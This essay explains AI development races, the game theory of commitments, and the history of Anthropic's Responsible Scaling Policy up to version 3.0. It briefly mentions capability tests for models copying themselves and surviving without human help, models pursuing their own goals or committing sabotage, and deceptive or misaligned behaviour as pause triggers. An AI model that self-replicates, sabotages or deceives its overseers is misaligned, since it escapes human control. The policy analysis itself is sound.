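# Committing in advance to safety and escalation limits in AI development races

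## Limits, commitments and races explained

Companies and states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes declare in advance a limit they will not cross. They give up little by declaring it while it is far off, but they may have to give up a lot to keep to it.

A developer's newest model may be close to a dangerous level of ability at which the company promised to stop, while its nearest rival is a few weeks behind. If the developer stops and the rival does not, the rival will soon have the stronger model, and the public will face much the same danger from a different company. If the developer carries on, it keeps its lead, but nobody has much reason to believe its next promise. The company may well have meant what it said two years earlier, when stopping at that level looked like the best plan. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the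 plan that was best when it was made is no longer the best choice when the time comes to follow it. The problem is current for AI companies, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to pause and later dropped the pledge.

A limit is a stopping point. A safety limit restricts an actor's own development work, usually through an if-then commitment to apply stated safeguards or pause if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. An escalation limit restricts what an actor will do to a rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines one example, a pledge by the United States not to trample its adversaries even if AI gave it the power to do so. The idea of escalation limits comes from the study of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) wrote that "limited war requires limits", and added that limits require agreement, or at least some mutual recognition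 of where they lie.

A race is a competition in which being ahead brings rewards and caution slows a developer down. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this as a choice between safe and unsafe work that two developers make in every round. Safe work costs more and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work moves faster, but outsiders may discover the neglect, in which case the product earns nothing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing) at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate below one. Once the leading firm's capability passes that threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Pacing means slowing down so that safety can keep up.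 Pausing above the threshold does not end the danger in this model, because existing capabilities keep producing risk until safety catches up.

States as well as companies can race to develop AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which players fell into races between companies, between state-backed companies, and directly between states.

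### Commitments, threats and promises

A pre-commitment is a step someone takes now to make a later choice impossible or damaging to themselves, so that others can rely on them not to make it. Schelling's central observation was that giving up freedom of choice can be an advantage. If two drivers are on course to collide and one speeds up until he cannot stop, the other has to yield once he realises this.

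Schelling separated three moves that people often confuse. A *commitment* fixes what an actor will do, whatever the other side does. A *threat* fixes how the actor will react. The actor declares that if the other side misbehaves, it will respond with something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. If the actor would want to do it anyway, Schelling preferred to call the declaration a warning. A *promise* is a commitment that the other side can enforce or waive. His example is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Nobody wants to be sued, but a firm that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money.

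A developer's published pledge to stop depends on what the model can do and doesn't mention the rival, so from the rival's side it works as an unconditional commitment. Unless a law or contract backs it, the pledge is also not a promise in Schelling's sense, because the rival can neither enforce it nor waive it. An escape clause is a written condition under which the developer may drop its limit. If that condition is that a rival has pressed ahead, the pledge becomes a conditional commitment, a binding undertaking to show restraint only if the rival does too.

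The wording of a commitment also matters. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see weakens a threat, and that a limit may have to be tied to visible actions, even somewhat arbitrary ones, because nobody can check intentions. A developer that sets a threshold such as "seriously dangerous" can decide, when the time comes, that its model has not reached it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) asked how a state leader can make others believe a commitment when bluffing is tempting. The leader can *tie hands* by creating a penalty that he suffers only if he backs down, such as the anger of voters to whom he made the pledge. He can also *sink costs* by paying up front for something like a troop mobilisation. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands, though this carries a greater risk of war. CSET, a technology-policy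 centre at Georgetown University, applies both ideas to AI, treating a public commitment to test models as tying hands and money spent on testing facilities as a sunk cost.

A rival may infer from a sunk cost that the developer cares about safety, but the money is gone either way, so it doesn't change how a developer near its threshold compares stopping with continuing. Tying hands does change that comparison because it adds a penalty for continuing, so it is the only one of the two that addresses time inconsistency. The developer can still take the forbidden option and accept the penalty, whereas what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee makes the option difficult or impossible to take.

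Real actions usually combine more than one type of signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, showed that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more types, which are fixed costs that the actor will pay later (such as the upkeep of a base) and costs paid now that the actor can recoup by keeping its word. In his experiments, tied-hands and sunk-cost signals were more convincing than free ones only when the cost was high. If that carries over to AI companies, a pledge that risks only a day of bad press should not reassure anyone.

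### Three games

The rival's preferences determine whether a firm commitment to restraint helps the developer that makes it. Three standard two-player games illustrate this. Each player either restrains itself or races. The developer's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both restrain | Developer restrains, rival races | Developer races, rival restrains | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
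| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Assurance game | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better reply to anything the other side does. A developer that races earns 5 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls this strict dominance. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained themselves. If the developer commits unconditionally to restraint, the rival still races, because racing earns it 5 instead of 3, and the developer gets 0. A firmer commitment only makes it safer for the rival to exploit the developer's restraint.

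Suppose instead that the developer binds itself to restrain if, and only if, the rival restrains. The rival then gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. It can no longer get 5 by racing alone, so it restrains. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes this solution, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) confirms that no unconditional commitment by one side can achieve the same result.

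One half of the conditional commitment is harder to keep than the other. "We will race if you race" is only a warning, because a developer facing a racing rival prefers 1 to 0 anyway. "We will restrain if you restrain" needs binding, because a developer whose rival has stopped could get 5 by racing instead of 3 by restraining. The rival has to see the commitment and believe it, and the developer has to see what the rival does before acting itself. Schelling noted that if one side can move first, only the other needs to be able to bind itself, but if both must move at the same time, both need enforceable promises. AI developers train their models in parallel, so they are closer to the harder case of simultaneous moves.

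In the assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only out of fear that the other will. If one developer binds itself to restrain, its rival gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so the rival restrains. An unconditional commitment therefore works without any threat. Without a commitment, the two sides may both race, and get 2, because each expects the other to. With these payoffs, a player should restrain only if it puts the chance that the other will restrain above two-thirds. Brundage applies the same reasoning to AI in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He argues that it is easier to play safe when you know that others are doing so, and that without believable signals there will be more corner-cutting.

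Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other. The worst outcome is that neither swerves. If a developer commits to restraint, its rival gets 3 by also showing restraint or 5 by racing. The rival therefore races, and the developer gets 1, which is better than a crash but gives the rival the advantage. A developer can do better by committing to race. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, which forces the other to swerve. But if both drivers do this, both get −10. For this reason, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the power to make credible commitments as "dual-use", since it can support cooperation but also extortion and brinkmanship.

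In theory, a conditional commitment would also work in chicken, because the rival would get 3 by holding back and −10 by racing. But the commitment to race if the rival races, which was only a warning in the prisoner's dilemma, is a real threat here. The rival knows that once it has raced, carrying out the threat would leave the developer 11 points worse off than holding back.

### Which game is an AI race?

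Much of the disagreement about binding depends on this question. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing to build human-level AI treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that case, arguing that racing raises several risks, has smaller benefits than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how the same choice can turn into different games. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks losing control of the technology would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If they think the harm would be comparatively small, the only stable outcome is a race, and the incentive to race is strongest when the two are nearly level, roughly as the developer and its rival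 are in the opening example. If they think the harm would be greater, the contest can become an assurance game, and if they think it would be very great, both pause out of self-interest. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15 per cent is a judgement drawn from surveys of experts, so the mechanism matters more than the exact boundaries between the games.

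Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a different way. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting joint pacing on the safety threshold is not. When the hazard is high, the reverse is true. At hazard levels in between, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game, and what each firm expects the other to do can determine which one occurs.

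The length of the race can also change the game. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, against 1 each if both play safe, so a single round is no dilemma. Over a whole race, though, the risk of disaster from cutting corners builds up. Two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe ones 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both players can expect fewer points if they both cut corners than if they both play safe, even though cutting corners still looks better in every round.

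### Three kinds of time pressure

People often say that a race leaves "no time" for restraint. That can mean three different things, and they break limits in different ways.

A *short horizon* means that the actors expect the race to end soon. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the horizon as the number of development rounds, and compares races of few rounds with races of many. The horizon matters because, as Schelling observed, trust often rests on the expectation of further dealings, and a party that cheats today loses all the later agreements. In an example where the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are weekly earnings, a developer needs two weeks to discover that its rival has broken a mutual pause, after which both race. With twelve weeks left, the rival earns 20 by cheating and 36 by keeping to the pause. With three weeks left, it earns 11 by cheating and 9 by keeping to the pause. The limit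 therefore fails when the horizon is short, even though the detection lag and the developers' character are the same.

A *short response time* means that a developer has little time to answer a rival's move after detecting it. For example, a developer that has paused might see its rival resume training. If the rival will be ahead in two weeks and the developer needs a month to restart, even perfect monitoring won't let it respond in time. A developer that foresees this may refuse to pause, or may resume on a rumour, which is preemption (acting first for fear that the rival is about to). Strategists call a confrontation crisis-stable when neither side gains by moving first, and short response times reduce that stability.

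A *short deliberation time* means that decision-makers have little time to think or consult. A company's board might receive an ambiguous test result in the evening and have to decide by morning whether the model has crossed the threshold. In its haste, the board may break a limit that it would have kept after a week's reflection, or misread a rival's routine work as a breach. Faster communication can win back some of that time. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process. A limit written down in calmer conditions can also help, because the board has already done much of the thinking, provided that the written threshold fits the case.

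## The case for binding yourself early

Supporters of early limits argue that a written limit helps a board that must judge an ambiguous test result overnight. They also point to commercial pressure. By the time a model nears a dangerous level, the developer has spent heavily on training it, its investors want a product, and its rivals are close behind, so everyone involved in the decision has a reason to read the test result generously. Two years earlier, the same people can discuss where to stop without worrying about this quarter's revenue. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that safety work sometimes needs sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

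Committing early also makes agreement easier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still accept the same conditional promise. Those who expect the danger soon think the promise will quickly force real safeguards, while those who expect it late or never think the promise will require little beyond some testing.

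### Why the best plan changes

Economists came to the underlying problem by two routes. One was *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which studied a single person planning his own spending. It opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

A person may weigh a future event differently as it gets closer. Suppose a developer counts anything that happens this year in full and anything later at half. It is considering a pause next year that would bring a loss of 4 that year and safety benefits worth 6 the year after. Today it halves both, so it compares a loss of 2 with a benefit of 3 and plans to pause. Next year, the loss counts in full and the benefit still counts at half, so the developer compares 4 with 3 and does not pause, although it has learned nothing new.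 Strotz showed that a planner is sure to keep to a plan when reconsidering it only if they discount all future dates at one constant rate.

Strotz argued that a planner who knows this about himself has two options. He can precommit, either irrevocably or "by contriving a penalty for his future self", or he can give up the ideal plan and settle for the best one he will actually follow.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a planner can have reason to abandon an earlier plan even if he is patient, well informed and never changes his goals. In their account, this happens because other people act on what they expect him to do later. A government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it would build no levees if nobody lived there. But people know that the government will want to protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and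 the government then builds the levees. Patents are a closer match for an AI race because the other side acts before the promise has to be kept. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

The mathematics is short. Let π₂ be the policy that the government chooses in the second period, x₁ and x₂ what other people do in the first and second periods, and S the result for society. When the time comes to choose π₂, x₁ has already happened, so the policymaker treats it as fixed. Someone planning in advance would add a further term to the calculation:

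(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

This term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier behaviour, multiplied by that behaviour's total effect on the result. The two calculations agree only if the term is zero. For a developer, π₂ is the decision to pause, and x₁ is whatever the rival did beforehand because it expected the pause. Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness is not the cause. The policymaker considers the whole future, but nothing makes him count the effect of his choice on decisions others have already taken.

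An AI company that says it will pause if a pause looks right at the time has a problem, because its rival must decide how far to trust it before that time comes. The company is relying on an argument for discretion that looked unbeatable before 1977. As the economist Stanley Fischer recalled in 1988, the argument was that a policymaker could always adopt a desirable policy without being bound by a rule.

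### What a promise is worth, and what holds it

Suppose a rival will slow its own work if it believes a developer's promise to pause at a threshold. The rival's slowdown is worth 10 to the developer, and the pause sets the developer back 6. If the developer makes the promise and keeps it, its net gain is 4. Without a promise it gains 0, so the promise is worth making.

But the rival has to act first. Once it has held back, the developer ends with 10 if it carries on and only 4 if it pauses. The rival can work this out, so it doesn't hold back, and the developer gets 0.

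With a penalty of 8 for breaking the promise, carrying on brings 2 (10 minus 8), while pausing still brings 4. The developer will therefore pause, and the rival can see that it will, so the promise works. The developer never incurs the penalty, and it gains 4 because it has made one of its own options worse.

| Penalty for breach | Cost of pausing | Result if the developer pauses | Result if it carries on | Is the promise credible? |
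|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 10 | No |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 2 | No |

In the last row, the race is closer and a pause lowers the developer's payoff by 9. The developer would still come out 1 ahead by promising to pause and keeping its word, so it still wants to be believed. But the penalty no longer deters it from breaking the promise, because it now gains 2 by carrying on.

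A promise to pause is worth making if the developer gains more from the rival's restraint than it loses by pausing. The developer will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the loss from pausing. The rival's restraint doesn't affect that second decision, because the developer has it either way. A developer that wants others to believe its promise therefore has to set a penalty large enough to outweigh the loss from pausing in the closest race it can imagine, and most penalties available to a company do not grow as the race tightens.

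The example also assumes that a rival who believes the promise will show restraint in return. In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise would not lead a rival to do so, and Anthropic's first policy was close to unconditional. Anthropic (2023) wrote in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not justify such a risk from its own. The company hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy the policy and compete on safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, which is evidence that rivals will publish similar documents but not that any of them slowed down.

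### The if-then commitments of 2023

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can set in advance different responses to different circumstances, rather than requiring the same conduct in all of them. An if-then commitment is a rule of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause, so the design described here is no longer in effect.

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, which meant it showed early signs of dangerous ability but posed no real risk of catastrophe yet. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, or if it completed half of a listed set of tasks testing whether it could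 copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic took catastrophe to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each level came with safeguards and a stage by which they had to be in place. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model, and states could do so only at significant expense. Before deploying an ASL-3 model, it would have leading experts try to extract dangerous help from it, and would deploy it only if they failed. Anthropic would also define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that the next limit always existed before the company could reach it.

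Anthropic had to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin below the real danger point. If a test triggered, training could continue only if the safeguards were ready. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was in fact close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock it down and executives would consider deleting it.

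A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what any such policy should contain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its version. The paper called for limits, the protections needed at each, a testing procedure, a readiness to pause, and some form of accountability, so that a company could not change its policy in a rushed or opaque way. Some supporters saw RSPs as the most practical form of pause available. The forum post *RSPs are pauses done right* complained that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy, whereas RSPs specified what would make development stop and restart.

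Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper works through one commitment in detail. It covers any model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests a person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a chance of success above, for instance, 10 per cent. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

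Much of the hoped-for benefit was in the years before a company reached the threshold. A company that expects to reach a capability level in two years, and knows it must stop there without better security, has a reason to hire security staff now. Anthropic called this a forcing function and counts it among the things that worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic is judging its own policy, and it might have built some of the filters anyway. It also says the cost was reasonable. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a deadline can bring work forward, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept its promise if stopping had been expensive.

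### Who can waive the promise, and how fast

A penalty does no good if the developer can cancel it when it falls due, so the first thing to look for is an escape clause. Karnofsky suggests one that lets a developer stop complying if some actor outside the system is close to building more capable models. The developer itself decides whether this condition is met, so it can release itself as soon as it chooses to. METR proposed a version that is harder to use. The developer must first have exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation, and must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own work is no longer safe. Few executives would want to make that announcement, so having to make it acts as a penalty for using the clause.

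*Publication* lets outsiders notice a breach but not prevent one. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish changes before applying them, but under the July 2026 wording it may publish a change on the day it takes effect. The company can therefore waive its published limits within a day if it does so openly. Anthropic's version log (2026) shows that changes have become more frequent. Version 1.0 lasted almost thirteen months, whereas five versions took effect between late February and early July 2026. Many of the edits were minor, and some added oversight. But in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

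*Board approval* adds a procedural step. Under the original policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. The Trust could not veto changes, and a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* doubted that it would be a meaningful check in practice. The Trust has since gained some power. Under the current policy, both the board and the Trust must approve any report that justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals pose similar risks anyway. But the board can still remove this veto by amending the policy, and it only needs to consult the Trust first. Directors also face pressure from the same investors and rivals as the managers they supervise.

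*Outside auditors* can neither waive nor enforce a limit, but they can make it harder to breach one quietly. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. In some cases outside experts must also review its risk reports, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. If a few weeks could decide a race, either review may come too late. A company can also loosen a rule after breaking it. In a 2024 self-review, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and its new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. Its reason, that rushed tests are worse tests, is sensible, but the company was still setting its own deadline.

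*Staff expectations* are harder for management to cancel. Employees who joined because of the promise will still feel that the company broke it, even if the board votes to drop it, and losing them would hurt a developer in a close race. Anthropic's current rules give staff some means to hold the company to its promises. At least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. But nobody knows in advance how large the penalty for breaking a promise will be, because each employee decides separately whether to object or leave, and some may come to share management's view that the race has changed everything.

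A contract lets the other party waive a limit, so the choice of that party matters a great deal. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its distribution partners to accept the same or similar safety measures when they used its models. A contract could also bind the developer, for example by making it pay a large sum if it trained past a threshold without safeguards. But a distributor earns more from a newer model and would probably be willing to waive the payment. The contract would need a counterparty that wanted the limit kept, such as a public body or a safety charity. The developer could then escape the limit only by negotiating or paying.

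*Law* is the slowest kind of commitment to undo, because a company can't repeal a statute itself. Anthropic credits policies like its own with helping to shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which require developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These rules make it harder for a company to have no policy, but they still let the developer write much of its framework, including the limits. The law therefore does most to keep a company to its promises when it also restricts later changes to the framework.

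### Is a self-written policy only a plan?

A critic can object that a company that writes, interprets and amends its own policy has announced a plan without binding itself to anything. Anthropic's descriptions of its policy invite this objection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) calls the original version a "public commitment". Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, says that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally and describes the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

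The people who designed these policies concede most of this. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and said it did not intend them to replace regulation. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect them, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw them as prototypes that would help companies learn which tests and safeguards were practical. Auditors would follow, and governments might be able to write the results into regulation in as little as two years or so.

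Even a mere plan can change the calculation, however. In the worked example, the promise failed when the loss from pausing rose to 9 against a penalty of 8. If the developer has spent the previous two years building its safeguards, it may need to stop for only a few weeks, and the loss might fall to 5. The same penalty would then be enough to make it keep the promise. The first policy's promise to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause would also reduce the loss. Both measures depend on the company following its plan in the years when doing so requires little sacrifice, which is much easier than showing restraint at the threshold.

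A dated commitment also lets outsiders see when a developer has retreated from it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a limit written in 2020, under which developers would pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that models have since done this or come close. The limit was chosen with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of what a company would have promised. But because no developer had made that promise in 2020, none had to break it or explain a change of mind when the behaviour appeared.

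## The case for keeping discretion

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It still thought the industry needed safety limits, but no longer thought one company should keep to them alone. Some critics of early limits go further and would make no binding promises. They think slowing down lets a rival take the lead, or that nobody can know years ahead where a limit belongs.

### What version 3.0 changed

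Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaces the old promise to pause with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for every leading developer, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most over security. One threshold covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. For such a model, the industry list calls for security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal it. Anthropic's own list instead offers research into unconventional security methods, complete logs of its AI development, and published progress reports. Anthropic had previously committed to the tighter standard itself, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an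 assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead of its current models.

Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards and promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also added two kinds of document. Risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. By early April, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither goal looks like it could have delayed a model.

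An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay for safety. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make that argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to, but won't necessarily delay.

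These commitments are conditional, and they leave out the hardest case. If Anthropic's nearest rival were careless and only a few weeks behind, Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all its competitors would be safe, so the commitments would not require it to delay. Even in the cases the appendix covers, Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. By July 2026 Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but rivals cannot rely on this statement of intent.

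### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

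Anthropic had also expected in 2023 that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help. Instead, governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Anthropic also pointed to a RAND study that found the strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

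Binding commitments can also discourage honesty, because a company that must pause when it declares a threshold reached has a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, says he felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

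On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. Reaching it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both thresholds with a single one at the higher level.

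Karnofsky's point is serious, but it also shows that the old promise had some force. Nobody would have felt pressure to slant a test result if everyone had expected the company to ignore the result. The pressure arose because the company that stood to lose from a pause also decided whether its model had triggered one. An outside judge could have eased that pressure without removing the limit.

### Karnofsky's defence

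Karnofsky never expected voluntary policies to stop a race, and he now objects to rigid commitments themselves. He thinks a rigid commitment helps prevent bad decisions if its author foresaw what would happen, but otherwise makes good decisions harder. He now believes that people predict the future correctly less often than he once thought.

Karnofsky's main example is security. Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would have required protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. He says staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable.

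He also doubts that one developer pausing alone would warn others of danger. For a long period, a developer may be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. If it paused during that period, it might seem to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity. For that reason he rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of today's race. If he is right about those rivals, conditional commitments would not influence them either, because a promise to hold back if the other side does can only sway a rival that prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

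Karnofsky responds to the charge that Anthropic broke a promise by saying that the company could always revise the policy, and that its text had always allowed for rivals who did not follow suit. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. He would like people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad.

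### What people had been led to believe

Other people remember the old policy as a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that it bound them to a mast, the image from the *Odyssey* that Strotz began with. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects this testimony and some of the written record. In one exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they could never change.

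Another employee, Drake Thomas, supports the new version but concedes much of the complaint. He says much of the original text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, showed poor judgement by making the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He also accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety. So although Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its promise, it also gained from people who did not expect it to do so in this way.

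Few people in the dispute want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that the company was right to abandon it, but that it should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz agrees, and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before a model forced it to. But he argues that the company has made trust harder to establish between developers and with governments, and that from now on it should say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them.

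He also argues that whatever strength the old promise had came from the threat of public anger. If outsiders gave companies the fair hearing Karnofsky requests and judged every revision purely on its merits, a company could drop a burdensome limit whenever it had a respectable argument for doing so, and in a close race it will nearly always have one.

Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but came to see it more positively. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they preferred that it admit this rather than keep a commitment it would not follow. They welcome the reports on internal models, which no other leading developer publishes in such a structured way. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, since doing so no longer breaks a prominent promise. They also think other companies may copy the retreat without copying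 the reports.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have bound itself more tightly without risking its place in the race, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability. They add that if the problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. Later that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals for pacing the whole industry.

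Chris Painter of METR raised a different worry. Without a fixed threshold for everyone to treat as an alarm, danger may increase so gradually that no single report seems like a reason to stop.

### Clauses about what rivals do

An escape clause lets a party commit to a limit while still allowing for a careless rival. The London naval treaties of the 1930s had such clauses, and AI developers' safety policies have had them too.

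| Policy | What a rival must do first | What the developer may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Scale so recklessly that it is likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | Pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act |
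| OpenAI (2025) | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements, subject to four conditions |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Nothing | Fall short of its industry-wide recommendations, unless it has a clear lead or all its competitors are safe |

Anthropic's clause grew wider with each version. In 2023 it covered only an emergency, but by version 2 it covered an ordinary competitor that was about to pass a threshold with weaker safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do, or if it is clearly ahead. Under version 2 a rival had to reach the danger point first, or be about to, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to reach it.

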